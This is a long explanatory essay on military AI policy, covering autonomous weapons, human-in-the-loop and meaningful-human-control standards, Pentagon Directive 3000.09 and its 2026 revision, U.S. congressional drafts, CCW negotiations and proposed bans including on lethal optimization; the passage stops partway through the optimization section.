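# Human-in-the-loop requirements and bans on lethal optimization in military AI: what they guarantee and where they fail

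## Autonomous weapons and the people who control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Newer software can recognise far more kinds of object and does much of the work that comes before an attack. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), while campaigners, the Red Cross and some AI companies have pressed for limits. Most of the proposals concern what a human must do, and a human can act at several stages of an attack.

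### One attack, step by step

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on targeting, divides an attack on a newly discovered target, such as a truck that may carry a rocket launcher, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

When a drone's camera picks up a truck, someone has to classify it as a target to deal with now, a target that can wait for ordinary planning, something to leave alone, or an unknown to keep the sensors on. Software can do this first sorting, and armies are eager for it because they record more than they can watch. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in a report by the military news site Task & Purpose that "we didn't have the number of analysts".

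Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Either an analyst or recognition software may identify it, using its shape, its radio emissions or an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Tracking then keeps the truck in view and is mostly automated. If the sensors lose the truck, the crew has to fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

Most of the judgment happens in the fourth step, which the manual calls "target". Staff check that the truck fits the commander's guidance, that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction protects it. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Then someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses the attack. Software already does part of this work too. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US paper for the CCW talks,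 reported that planning tools take minutes to produce damage estimates that once took hours or days.

In the engage step, a crew must receive and understand the order. They keep checking the scene, since a bus may pull up beside the truck. If the weapon has its own guidance, onboard software steers it in the last seconds. Assessment, the last step, covers whether the weapon hit, what it destroyed, and whether the crew should strike again. Striking again requires a new decision to use force, which software may inform or, in principle, make.

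"The human" in these debates is usually several people. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. When one aircraft can both see and shoot, *JP 3-60* allows for finding a target and fixing its location almost at once, with a much shorter approval process.

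The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a human operator starts each action under the existing rules, while under the new doctrine AI could start some steps with human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

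### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, choosing targets and shooting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these positions to the categories in US policy.

With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only after a person has selected or approved the target. The corresponding American category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself, unsupervised. American policy counts on-the-loop weapons as autonomous, which seems right because the attack goes ahead if the operator falls asleep, whereas an in-the-loop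 weapon would not attack.

An autonomous weapon identifies what to hit by using a target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target, such as certain radar pulses or a small object closing on a ship at high speed. It matches only those readings, so a profile for a tank also fits a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people but does not fire weapons itself. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Every attack prepared this way can have a human in the loop, but the software has shaped what that human sees. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that are not weapons. CSIS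 wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select targets and direct force, because it believes the lethal decision is moving into that software.

Four weapons show how the scale works, and where it stops being much help.

The AMRAAM is a fire-and-forget anti-aircraft missile. The pilot chooses a target and launches, and the missile later uses its own radar to home in. That makes it semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. But the missile's radar will pick up whatever is in front of it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of the directive, accepts such missiles as semi-autonomous when they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Part of the human control therefore depends on how crews use the missile, which an inspector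 could not determine by examining the missile itself.

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx, is one step more autonomous. The crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so they set the gun to fire automatically at anything that matches its target profile. They can still switch it off, which makes them humans "on the loop". The Department of Defense exempts such guns from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that an operator supervises them, they target objects rather than people, and they defend a crewed vessel or occupied site against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle.

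The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a radar to attack. Whoever launches it chooses the area, the time and the target profile, but not the specific radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the US definition, and it is natural to describe the human as out of the loop. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) separately lists this use of autonomy, in which the weapon engages specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating it.

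Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, are harder to place on the scale. A pilot flies the drone, selects the target and gives up control for the final dive. If the radio link fails, the drone can keep pursuing that target by itself. Ukraine used drones with a comparable ability against Russian airfields in June 2025. The Switchblade counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, but that is a poor guide to whether anyone can still stop the attack. Once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off, so in that respect a Phalanx crew has more control than a Switchblade pilot.

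The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its settings and the rules for its use. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement.

The limits of the category "specific target groups" are also unclear. A commander may select a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If they may, they would operate much like the Harpy, even though the category implies that a person chose the target.

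### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners and crews to do everything feasible to spare civilians: verify the target, choose the weapon and timing carefully, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed.

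The Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, an example from the 2018 American paper, shows how the rules apply. The bridge carried military supplies, and US aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of the new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Under today's rules, distinction would allow a pilot to aim at the bridge but not at any houses beside it. Proportionality would require weighing the value of cutting the supply line against the civilian deaths likely on the bridge and from bombs that missed. Precautions would mean using a guided bomb if one was available and attacking when the bridge had no traffic.

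Software comes closest to applying the rule of distinction, at least when the target is a radar or a missile in flight. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that depends on the commander's plan, which may change within the hour. A target profile contains none of this information. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon therefore has to make the comparison in advance, when they may not know exactly where or when it will attack, and their judgment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon roams.

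### The case for autonomy and the case for limits

The United States argued for autonomy on humanitarian grounds in its 2018 paper. Accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads; one missile then under development was meant to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its target. Software that searches video for objects of interest could alert a commander to civilians nobody had noticed. Soldiers under fire are afraid and have to shoot back at once, with little time to check who else is there. A robot sent ahead of a patrol can face the first shots in the soldiers' place, and an automatic gun that stops incoming mortar rounds gives them time to think.

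Speed and the safety of soldiers are each arguments for autonomous weapons. An uncrewed aircraft, for example, would have avoided the rescue that CSIS describes, in which 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel recovered the two-person crew of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026.

The precision argument is sound as far as it goes, but much of the evidence for it supports better aim rather than letting software choose targets. At Thanh Hoa, people chose the bridge, and Directive 3000.09 excludes laser-guided bombs because an operator guides them by hand. A fairer example from the same paper is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and hit armoured vehicles instead of scattering over an area. But the comparison is with an unguided cluster bomb, not with a person choosing each vehicle.

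The first argument for limits is that an autonomous weapon's errors can be repeated at scale. A tired gunner who misreads a scene makes one mistake in one place, whereas a flaw in a target profile is present in every copy of the weapon, and all of them may meet the same misleading scene before anyone has understood the first failure. A human check helps only if it can keep up with the weapons. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported doubts that it can, raised at a hearing in Washington in September.

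Escalation is the same worry at the level of states. *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in which the American non-profit Arms Control Association calls for a binding treaty, warns that autonomous weapons could speed up fighting in a crisis between major powers and might hunt an adversary's nuclear forces. A government that thinks it is about to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first. This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, because no war has yet tested it.

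A different kind of objection concerns moral agency. In a text excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the International Committee of the Red Cross raises three linked concerns: people lose their agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility spreads until nobody clearly holds it, and victims lose their dignity. It suggests that these concerns might rule out using autonomous weapons against people altogether, and restrict their use against objects where people would be at risk.

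No accuracy score could answer that objection, though better testing might answer the one about error. Much of the argument between the two camps overlooks this difference. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that the CCW talks focus less on human control, which is a matter of process, and more on whether mistaken attacks go down, which is an outcome. Anyone who accepts that should favour whichever arrangement makes fewer mistakes, and people make many. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, writes about his Ranger platoon's twenty-seven-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and still argues for human judgment. In the Red Cross's view, even a machine that made fewer errors than the platoon should not be allowed to choose.

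This dispute has produced two kinds of rule. The first requires a person to keep making the decisions. It leaves the weapon lawful and governs how people use it, and its effect depends heavily on the wording. If a person must choose every target, for example, the fire-and-forget missile meets the requirement but the ship's gun does not. The second kind bans certain systems or uses, however closely a person supervises them. A ban might cover weapons whose target profiles describe human beings, or it might cover lethal optimization, a working term for software that chooses whom, when or how to attack so as to maximize a measure of harm to an enemy. An officer who approved, one by one, the names on a list drawn up by such software could meet the requirement for human decisions and still violate a ban on lethal optimization.

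## What "human judgment" and "human control" require

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone and authorizes it to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a 10 km by 10 km area for the next two hours. The commander has chosen the area, the period and the type of target, but the drone selects the individual vehicles, which the commander may never see.

A strict human-in-the-loop rule would forbid this order, because no person selects or approves any particular vehicle. The main standards in the debate are less simple. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", campaigners and the Red Cross want "meaningful human control", and the CCW talks in Geneva have produced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These standards lead to different conclusions about the drone despite their similar wording.

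### The American wording

The Department of Defense's current internal policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons that "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Each part of that phrase is open to interpretation.

The word "allow" makes the people who design and buy weapons responsible for making human judgment possible. Whether anyone then exercises it depends on other paragraphs, which require the armed services to certify that operators are trained to do so and require whoever authorizes an attack to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. "Commanders and operators" means that the judgment can come from an officer who planned the attack hours earlier rather than the person at the screen.

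In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and said no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between land and sea, and between functions of the same weapon. "Judgment" is broader than control because it covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to steer the weapon by hand.

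The same American paper preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. This is a good argument, and campaigners for meaningful human control make nearly the same one about people who press buttons without understanding what they are approving.

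Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites Directive 3000.09 to claim that a person has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomy. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that choose their own targets. When Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, presented it to reporters, he said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

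### Reviews, tests and the waiver

The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through procedure. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before units receive it, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

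At the first review, officials check that the design makes human judgment possible and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intends, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or its data that could cause failures. If the algorithms, missions, targets or environment later change substantially, the process starts again.

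The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts the supervised defensive guns described in the previous section, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The last group would include some jammers. The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selects human targets by itself always needs senior approval or a waiver, but the directive does not forbid it.

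Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and meet the judgment standard, but it is harder to tell what counts as passing. The directive requires the services to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which, according to its glossary, means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as the standard, because a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything. That is reasonable, but the directive sets no number for an acceptable level. It leaves the thresholds to the under secretary for research, so an outsider with the full text could not tell whether a given weapon had passed.

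In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or give waivers an expiry date. A waiver leaves in place the judgment standard and the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but it removes the senior officials' check that the services have carried out those duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a yearly report through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

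The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy, which grew out of six tenets in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

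Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and some were analysis tools that the directive does not cover. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction. So the survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, but it gives a reason to doubt that requiring monitoring, as the directive does, is enough to make it happen.

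The drone in the example would have to go through this whole procedure, including both approvals. It does not qualify as semi-autonomous, which would spare it the senior review, because an order to attack "any armoured vehicle" does not select a target group as the glossary defines it. The glossary excludes general classes of target, even a class as narrow as a single model of tank. The defensive exemptions do not apply either, because the drone is searching for targets to attack.

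Once it has them, the commander may give the order. The drone must stay inside the square and stop after two hours. The commander must use it as its designers and testers intended and take care to comply with the law of war, including by considering who else is likely to be in the square. The directive does not require a person to look at a vehicle before the drone destroys it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

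On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. Officials may still have made changes without publishing them. The Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it, and the law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress, not the public, of changes to the directive.

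The memorandum gives some hints about the direction. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it does not order the Pentagon to drop that standard. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An officer who could not stop any of one night's strikes, but studied them afterwards and had the software corrected before the next night's, would arguably meet that definition. The section on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not list mistaken attacks.

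Horowitz told NOTUS that the revision was not a great worry, because the military can be trusted to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. But a weapon is reliable if it does what its makers intended, and it can do that without human judgment. A drone that hits every armoured vehicle in the square, including one whose crew is surrendering, may be working exactly as specified. Horowitz seems to accept this, since he also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law.

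### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do roughly that in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang's article for the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), describes the provisions. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and attaches requirements to it. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its attack. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

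The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive. It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

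The records may be the most useful part. If the drone destroyed an armoured ambulance, an investigator could use them to tell whether the software had mistaken it for a troop carrier or the target profile had included ambulances from the start, which are different faults committed by different people.

NOTUS observes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. That seems right despite the bill's list of requirements, because the requirements describe the equipment. They would ensure that an operator had a screen and some means of stopping the attack, but would not determine what the operator had to know, or how long they had to think, before letting it go ahead.

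The bill's requirement for supervision and a means of stopping the attack would put a human on the loop of the hunting drone. How much this changes depends on whether the requirement still applies when jamming cuts the radio link. If it does, a weapon like the Harpy could not lawfully operate out of contact. If the stop command only has to work when the signal is good, the bill would change little for the weapons that worry critics most.

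Liang notes that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons in its text and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, instructs the Pentagon to update its directive while taking many of the same issues into account, but leaves more of the substance to the department. An official could consider every item on the Senate's list without adopting any of them.

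*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. The bill was not yet law at that point. In the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the title on research and testing has a section on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels but no general framework for autonomous weapons. Any part of the Senate's framework that survives must therefore be in the bill's later titles.

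### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 pressed it to explain what kind of control it meant. The group wanted meaningful control over each attack.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for Article 36, start from the premise that hardly anyone accepts a machine that uses force with no human control at all. Their second premise is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. They conclude that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its user needs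 accurate information about the weapon, the objective and the surroundings. They also require time for human judgment, a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

How much human judgment is required depends largely on what counts as an "individual attack". International humanitarian law requires commanders to judge proportionality and take precautions for each attack. If a drone's two-hour hunt across a hundred square kilometres counts as one attack, one judgment at the start covers every vehicle it destroys. The NGO Article 36 feared that states would stretch the idea of an attack this way until a single decision could cover a large part of a campaign.

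The Red Cross made the idea more specific in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It would confine these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. It would allow them only where civilians are absent, and require supervision by people who can intervene and switch them off in time.

Without details like these, the phrase does not guarantee much, because a government can adopt the campaigners' wording and still decide for itself how much control is meaningful. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the wording that several allies use. British defence doctrine now uses "meaningful human control", to be achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement", while another British document refers to "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment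 and care".

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control". They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake on seeing a child in the road has this kind of control even if no child ever appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person to a whole system of people, software and machines, and set two conditions for such control.

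One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system as a whole must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. One test is whether its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A drone that would destroy a tank even if the crew were climbing out with their hands up does not track the reason for sparing people who surrender. The response can come from either a person or the software.

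The other condition is tracing. The system's action must lead back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. If an engineer knows that the seeker confuses ambulances with troop carriers, while a commander accepts responsibility but has never heard of the problem, neither satisfies the condition.

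This account separates control from being in the loop. An operator who approves every target can fail either of its conditions, by not understanding the weapon or by having no way to respond to what is happening on the ground. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle meet both. Campaigners who insist on a human able to intervene may find that conclusion uncomfortable, but it follows from judging control by whether the system responds to reasons rather than by who operates it.

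The difficulty is deciding which reasons count. The commander and the soldiers being shelled by enemy tanks have a reason to destroy those tanks quickly, but the law provides reasons to wait and check. In a later paper on partly automated cars, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) arranged reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour, from a driver's immediate intentions out to the norms of society. Their scale helps to identify whose reasons a system is following, but not to decide whose should prevail. Tracking also comes in degrees, and there is no agreed threshold for how responsive to reasons a weapon must be.

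Even so, the order fairly clearly fails the tracking condition unless someone is watching who can call the drone off. Suppose a crew abandons its tank during the hunt and surrenders beside it, and later another tank stops next to a clinic. A human gunner would have a strong reason to hold fire in the first case and at least to stop and think in the second. A drone that matches only the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle would not respond to the surrender or the clinic. Limiting the hunt to empty desert would remove the risk to the clinic but not to the surrendering crew.

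Tracing is easier to satisfy. The commander needs to know what the seeker is likely to mistake for an armoured vehicle and to accept that they will answer for the outcome. Good training might achieve both. But a well-informed and fully accountable commander could still send out a weapon that cannot respond to what matters most once the weapon arrives.

Article 36 and the Red Cross would probably object to the same order for more practical reasons. Two hours is long enough for civilians to move into the square, and one decision covers an unknown number of strikes. They would be more likely to accept an order covering a smaller area for a shorter time, with an operator watching throughout.

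### The Geneva wording

Since 2023 a group of governmental experts under the CCW has had the task of formulating, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Paragraph 36 of the 2026 elements contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". (What the elements would define and prohibit is a separate matter.)

The phrase is a compromise. It combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control", and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which is close to the American "appropriate". Read literally, it is stricter than Directive 3000.09 because it calls for control as well as judgment. The two are different, since a commander can exercise excellent judgment in launching a weapon that nobody can recall. But "context-appropriate" applies to both nouns, so a state can always maintain that a particular context calls for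 very little control.

Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the phrase sets no new standard. If that is correct, paragraph 36 only describes what commanders must already do to comply with humanitarian law, and a state that considers its drones lawful has nothing to change. The opposite reading is arguable because the main treaties of humanitarian law regulate attacks without explicitly requiring human control over weapons. But a group that works by consensus cannot easily outvote a dissenting interpretation, and any state could later cite Türkiye's statement to support a narrow reading of the phrase.

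The group's 2023 report gives a better idea of what control might involve. In it, states agreed that control is needed to uphold humanitarian law and that, when necessary, they should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The commander in the example has limited the target type, duration and area, but not the scale. A single-use drone can destroy only one vehicle, but if the commander launches fifty of them, or one drone that can rearm and return, the same order authorizes far more destruction based on a single judgment.

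Beyond that, whether the order is acceptable depends on what is in the square. If it is empty desert except for an enemy armoured brigade, most delegations would probably find the commander's judgment and control appropriate to the context. If it contains a town and a road full of refugees, most would not, but the existing rules on precautions and proportionality could already prohibit that attack, much as Türkiye's reading implies.

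The wording could matter in the cases between these two, where the attack looks lawful at launch but the commander cannot call it off if the facts change. Under the American standard, sound judgment at launch can be enough. If "control" requires anything more, a state that sends a weapon out of reach for two hours should at least have to explain why it could not keep a way to stop it.

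## What a ban can forbid

A requirement for human judgment still lets a commander launch the hunting drone after enough deliberation, while a ban prohibits some launches whatever the commander decides. How many it prohibits depends on whether it covers attacks with unpredictable effects, attacks on certain kinds of target, a function such as picking targets without a person, or the delegation of one particular decision to a machine. Some of these bans would change the law of war and others would mostly repeat it, which explains much of the dispute in Geneva.

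### Effects

Bans on effects add the least. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its elements of a possible agreement in September 2026, with the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. Most of them go back to the group's earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). That draft forbids autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also forbids directing them at civilians or civilian objects, and using them "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

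All of this is already illegal, whatever the weapon. The ICRC still values the clause on effects, now paragraph 32, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the clause as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. For the drone in the 10 km square, the commander would have to know before launch what the seeker tends to confuse with an armoured vehicle, and be able to keep the damage within legal limits. If a busy road crosses the square and nobody has tested the seeker against buses, the launch is probably unlawful even if the drone hits only tanks.

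That is easier to apply than "do not attack indiscriminately". But the clause takes its standard of predictability from existing law, so governments that disagree about the law today would disagree about paragraph 32 in the same way.

### Targets

A ban on certain targets can outlaw attacks that are lawful now. Under existing law, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering, whether a person or a sensor picked the enemy out. In a working paper, the ICRC proposes to change this by forbidding states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

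The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, which under human rights law may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

The point about surrender seems the strongest of these. A weapon using a profile for a tank goes wrong when the crew climbs out, which is fairly rare, but one using a profile for a human figure will encounter wounded and surrendering people in almost any ground battle. Better sensors might one day recognise raised hands, which would weaken the argument from risk but not the Red Cross's separate objection that a machine should not choose a person to kill.

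This ban would apply based on what the weapon's sensor is designed to detect, regardless of who dies. A drone that targets tanks would remain lawful even though it kills their crews. A drone that homes in on mobile phones is harder to classify, because a phone is an object but its signal is a proxy for whoever is carrying it.

The ICRC's other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also allows attacks on ordinary objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops, then returns to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. Someone watching the bus might notice the change, but the judgment behind an autonomous weapon launched an hour earlier would be out of date.

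This restriction would limit armies more than it may seem to. The Thanh Hoa bridge was a military objective because of what crossed it, so the restriction would have forbidden autonomous weapons from attacking it. An army whose enemy drives pickup trucks would have little use for such weapons on land. But the commander's order to hunt armoured vehicles would comply with both proposals.

Earlier drafts contained a version of the by-nature restriction, but the group removed it. The ICRC asked the group to restore it and to add the ban on targeting people, so that the text would do more than restate the law. The group adopted neither proposal. The ICRC returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 in *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which calls on states to revisit the ban on anti-personnel weapons.

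### Functions

The broadest ban on a function would outlaw any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. Existing law does not specify who or what must select a target, so this ban would add more to it than any other proposal. It would also outlaw the shipboard guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which navies have relied on for decades and are unlikely to give up.

The International Committee of the Red Cross does not ask for this. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon, which is based on the functions of selecting and attacking targets, but the committee uses that definition to identify which weapons need rules. Many treaty supporters reason similarly. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, Switzerland describes a "two-tier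 approach" that prohibits certain systems and regulates the others.

A narrower rule could prevent a weapon from changing its own mission. The December draft asked states to ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Under this rule, a drone sent to attack armoured vehicles could not learn to attack fuel trucks on its own. But it could still do anything its original parameters allowed, and those could be very broad.

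### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Some bans reserve one decision for people. The clearest case is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Humanitarian law has rules about what the weapon may hit but none about who or what may order the launch.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, describes no procedure and does not bind their successors. It mattered mainly because China joined it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and Russia was not part of either.

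The 2022 commitment is broader than the 2024 statement. In it, the three Western governments promised human involvement in the actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, as well as those needed to carry it out. Suppose that software combining radar and satellite data reports forty incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to think agrees. A person has made the decision, which satisfies the 2024 statement. Under the 2022 commitment, people should also have been involved in producing the warning, where a false alarm is most likely to start.

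The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, described in the previous section, would write a ban into law. Liang reports that a bipartisan group of members of Congress sought the same thing in 2023. A statute would be more durable than a joint statement because a president could not drop it by changing policy. But it would bind only the United States. The proposed ban also leaves out nuclear targeting, so software could still rank the silos and command posts in the war plan that determines most of a president's options.

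The launch ban is the easiest of these prohibitions to agree on because governments give up so little by accepting it. No government has said it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, but many want drones that can find tanks.

### Lethal optimization

A ban on lethal optimization would also reserve a decision for people, but it is much harder to say which decision. "Lethal optimization" is a working term for software whose choices in an attack maximize harm to an enemy. No treaty uses the term, and the December 2025 draft does not mention optimization. Anyone who wants such a ban will have to define it, and "optimization" can mean at least three jobs in military software.

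Planning a flight path is the least objectionable kind of optimization. A person has already chosen the target, and the software looks for a route that saves fuel or avoids air defences. A ban on this would cover most modern missiles.

Software can also assign weapons to targets. If a commander has approved ten targets but has only six weapons, the software works out which target each weapon should hit to destroy the most military value. Operations researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s.

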